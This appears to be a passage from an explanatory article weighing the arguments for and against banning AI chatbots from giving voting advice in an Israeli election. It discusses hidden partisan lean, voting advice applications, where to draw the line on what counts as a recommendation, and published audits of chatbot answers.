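The best argument for a ban is that voters can't see when a chatbot leans towards a party. A friend who always recommends Likud has a known bias and influences only a few people, whereas a popular chatbot may answer hundreds of thousands of voters, and any lean would push many of them the same way. Researchers can test for a lean, but their results date quickly and may not hold for regular users' accounts.

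But a ban also withholds help from people who may need it. An Israeli choosing among 38 lists has to read a lot to make an informed choice, and many voters won't. In the German simulation, people with little interest in politics were among those with the most to gain from Gemini's advice. If they can't ask a chatbot, some will follow their families or the last video they saw, and those sources are biased too.

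Supporters of a ban can reply that voting advice applications already offer this help, using a published rule that anyone can examine. These applications are probably the better choice for a voter who is happy to answer a fixed set of questions. The argument is weaker for people who don't use such websites or whose main concern isn't among the questions. A chatbot can also explain an unfamiliar term or answer a follow-up question.

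A ban would also have to define what counts as a recommendation. Prohibiting only answers to "Who should I vote for?" would change little, because chatbots mostly refuse that question already, while prohibiting every answer that names parties would rule out the association's first two prompts. Requests in which a voter describes their opinions and asks which lists fit are harder to classify. Chatbots could still be allowed to set out where each list agrees and disagrees with the voter, without choosing one.

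Critics could say that compromise makes little difference. A voter who reads that one list agrees with them on five issues and another on two has in effect received a recommendation, and it may rest on the same errors. The association's best reply is that the voter can check those seven claims one by one, which was not possible with Gemini's 92% match for Beyachad.

The companies could reduce the risk of a hidden lean without refusing to help. Before an election, they could give their chatbots the same set of voter profiles many times and publish how often each list came first, and for which opinions. Neither the committee nor the association is reported to have asked them to do this.
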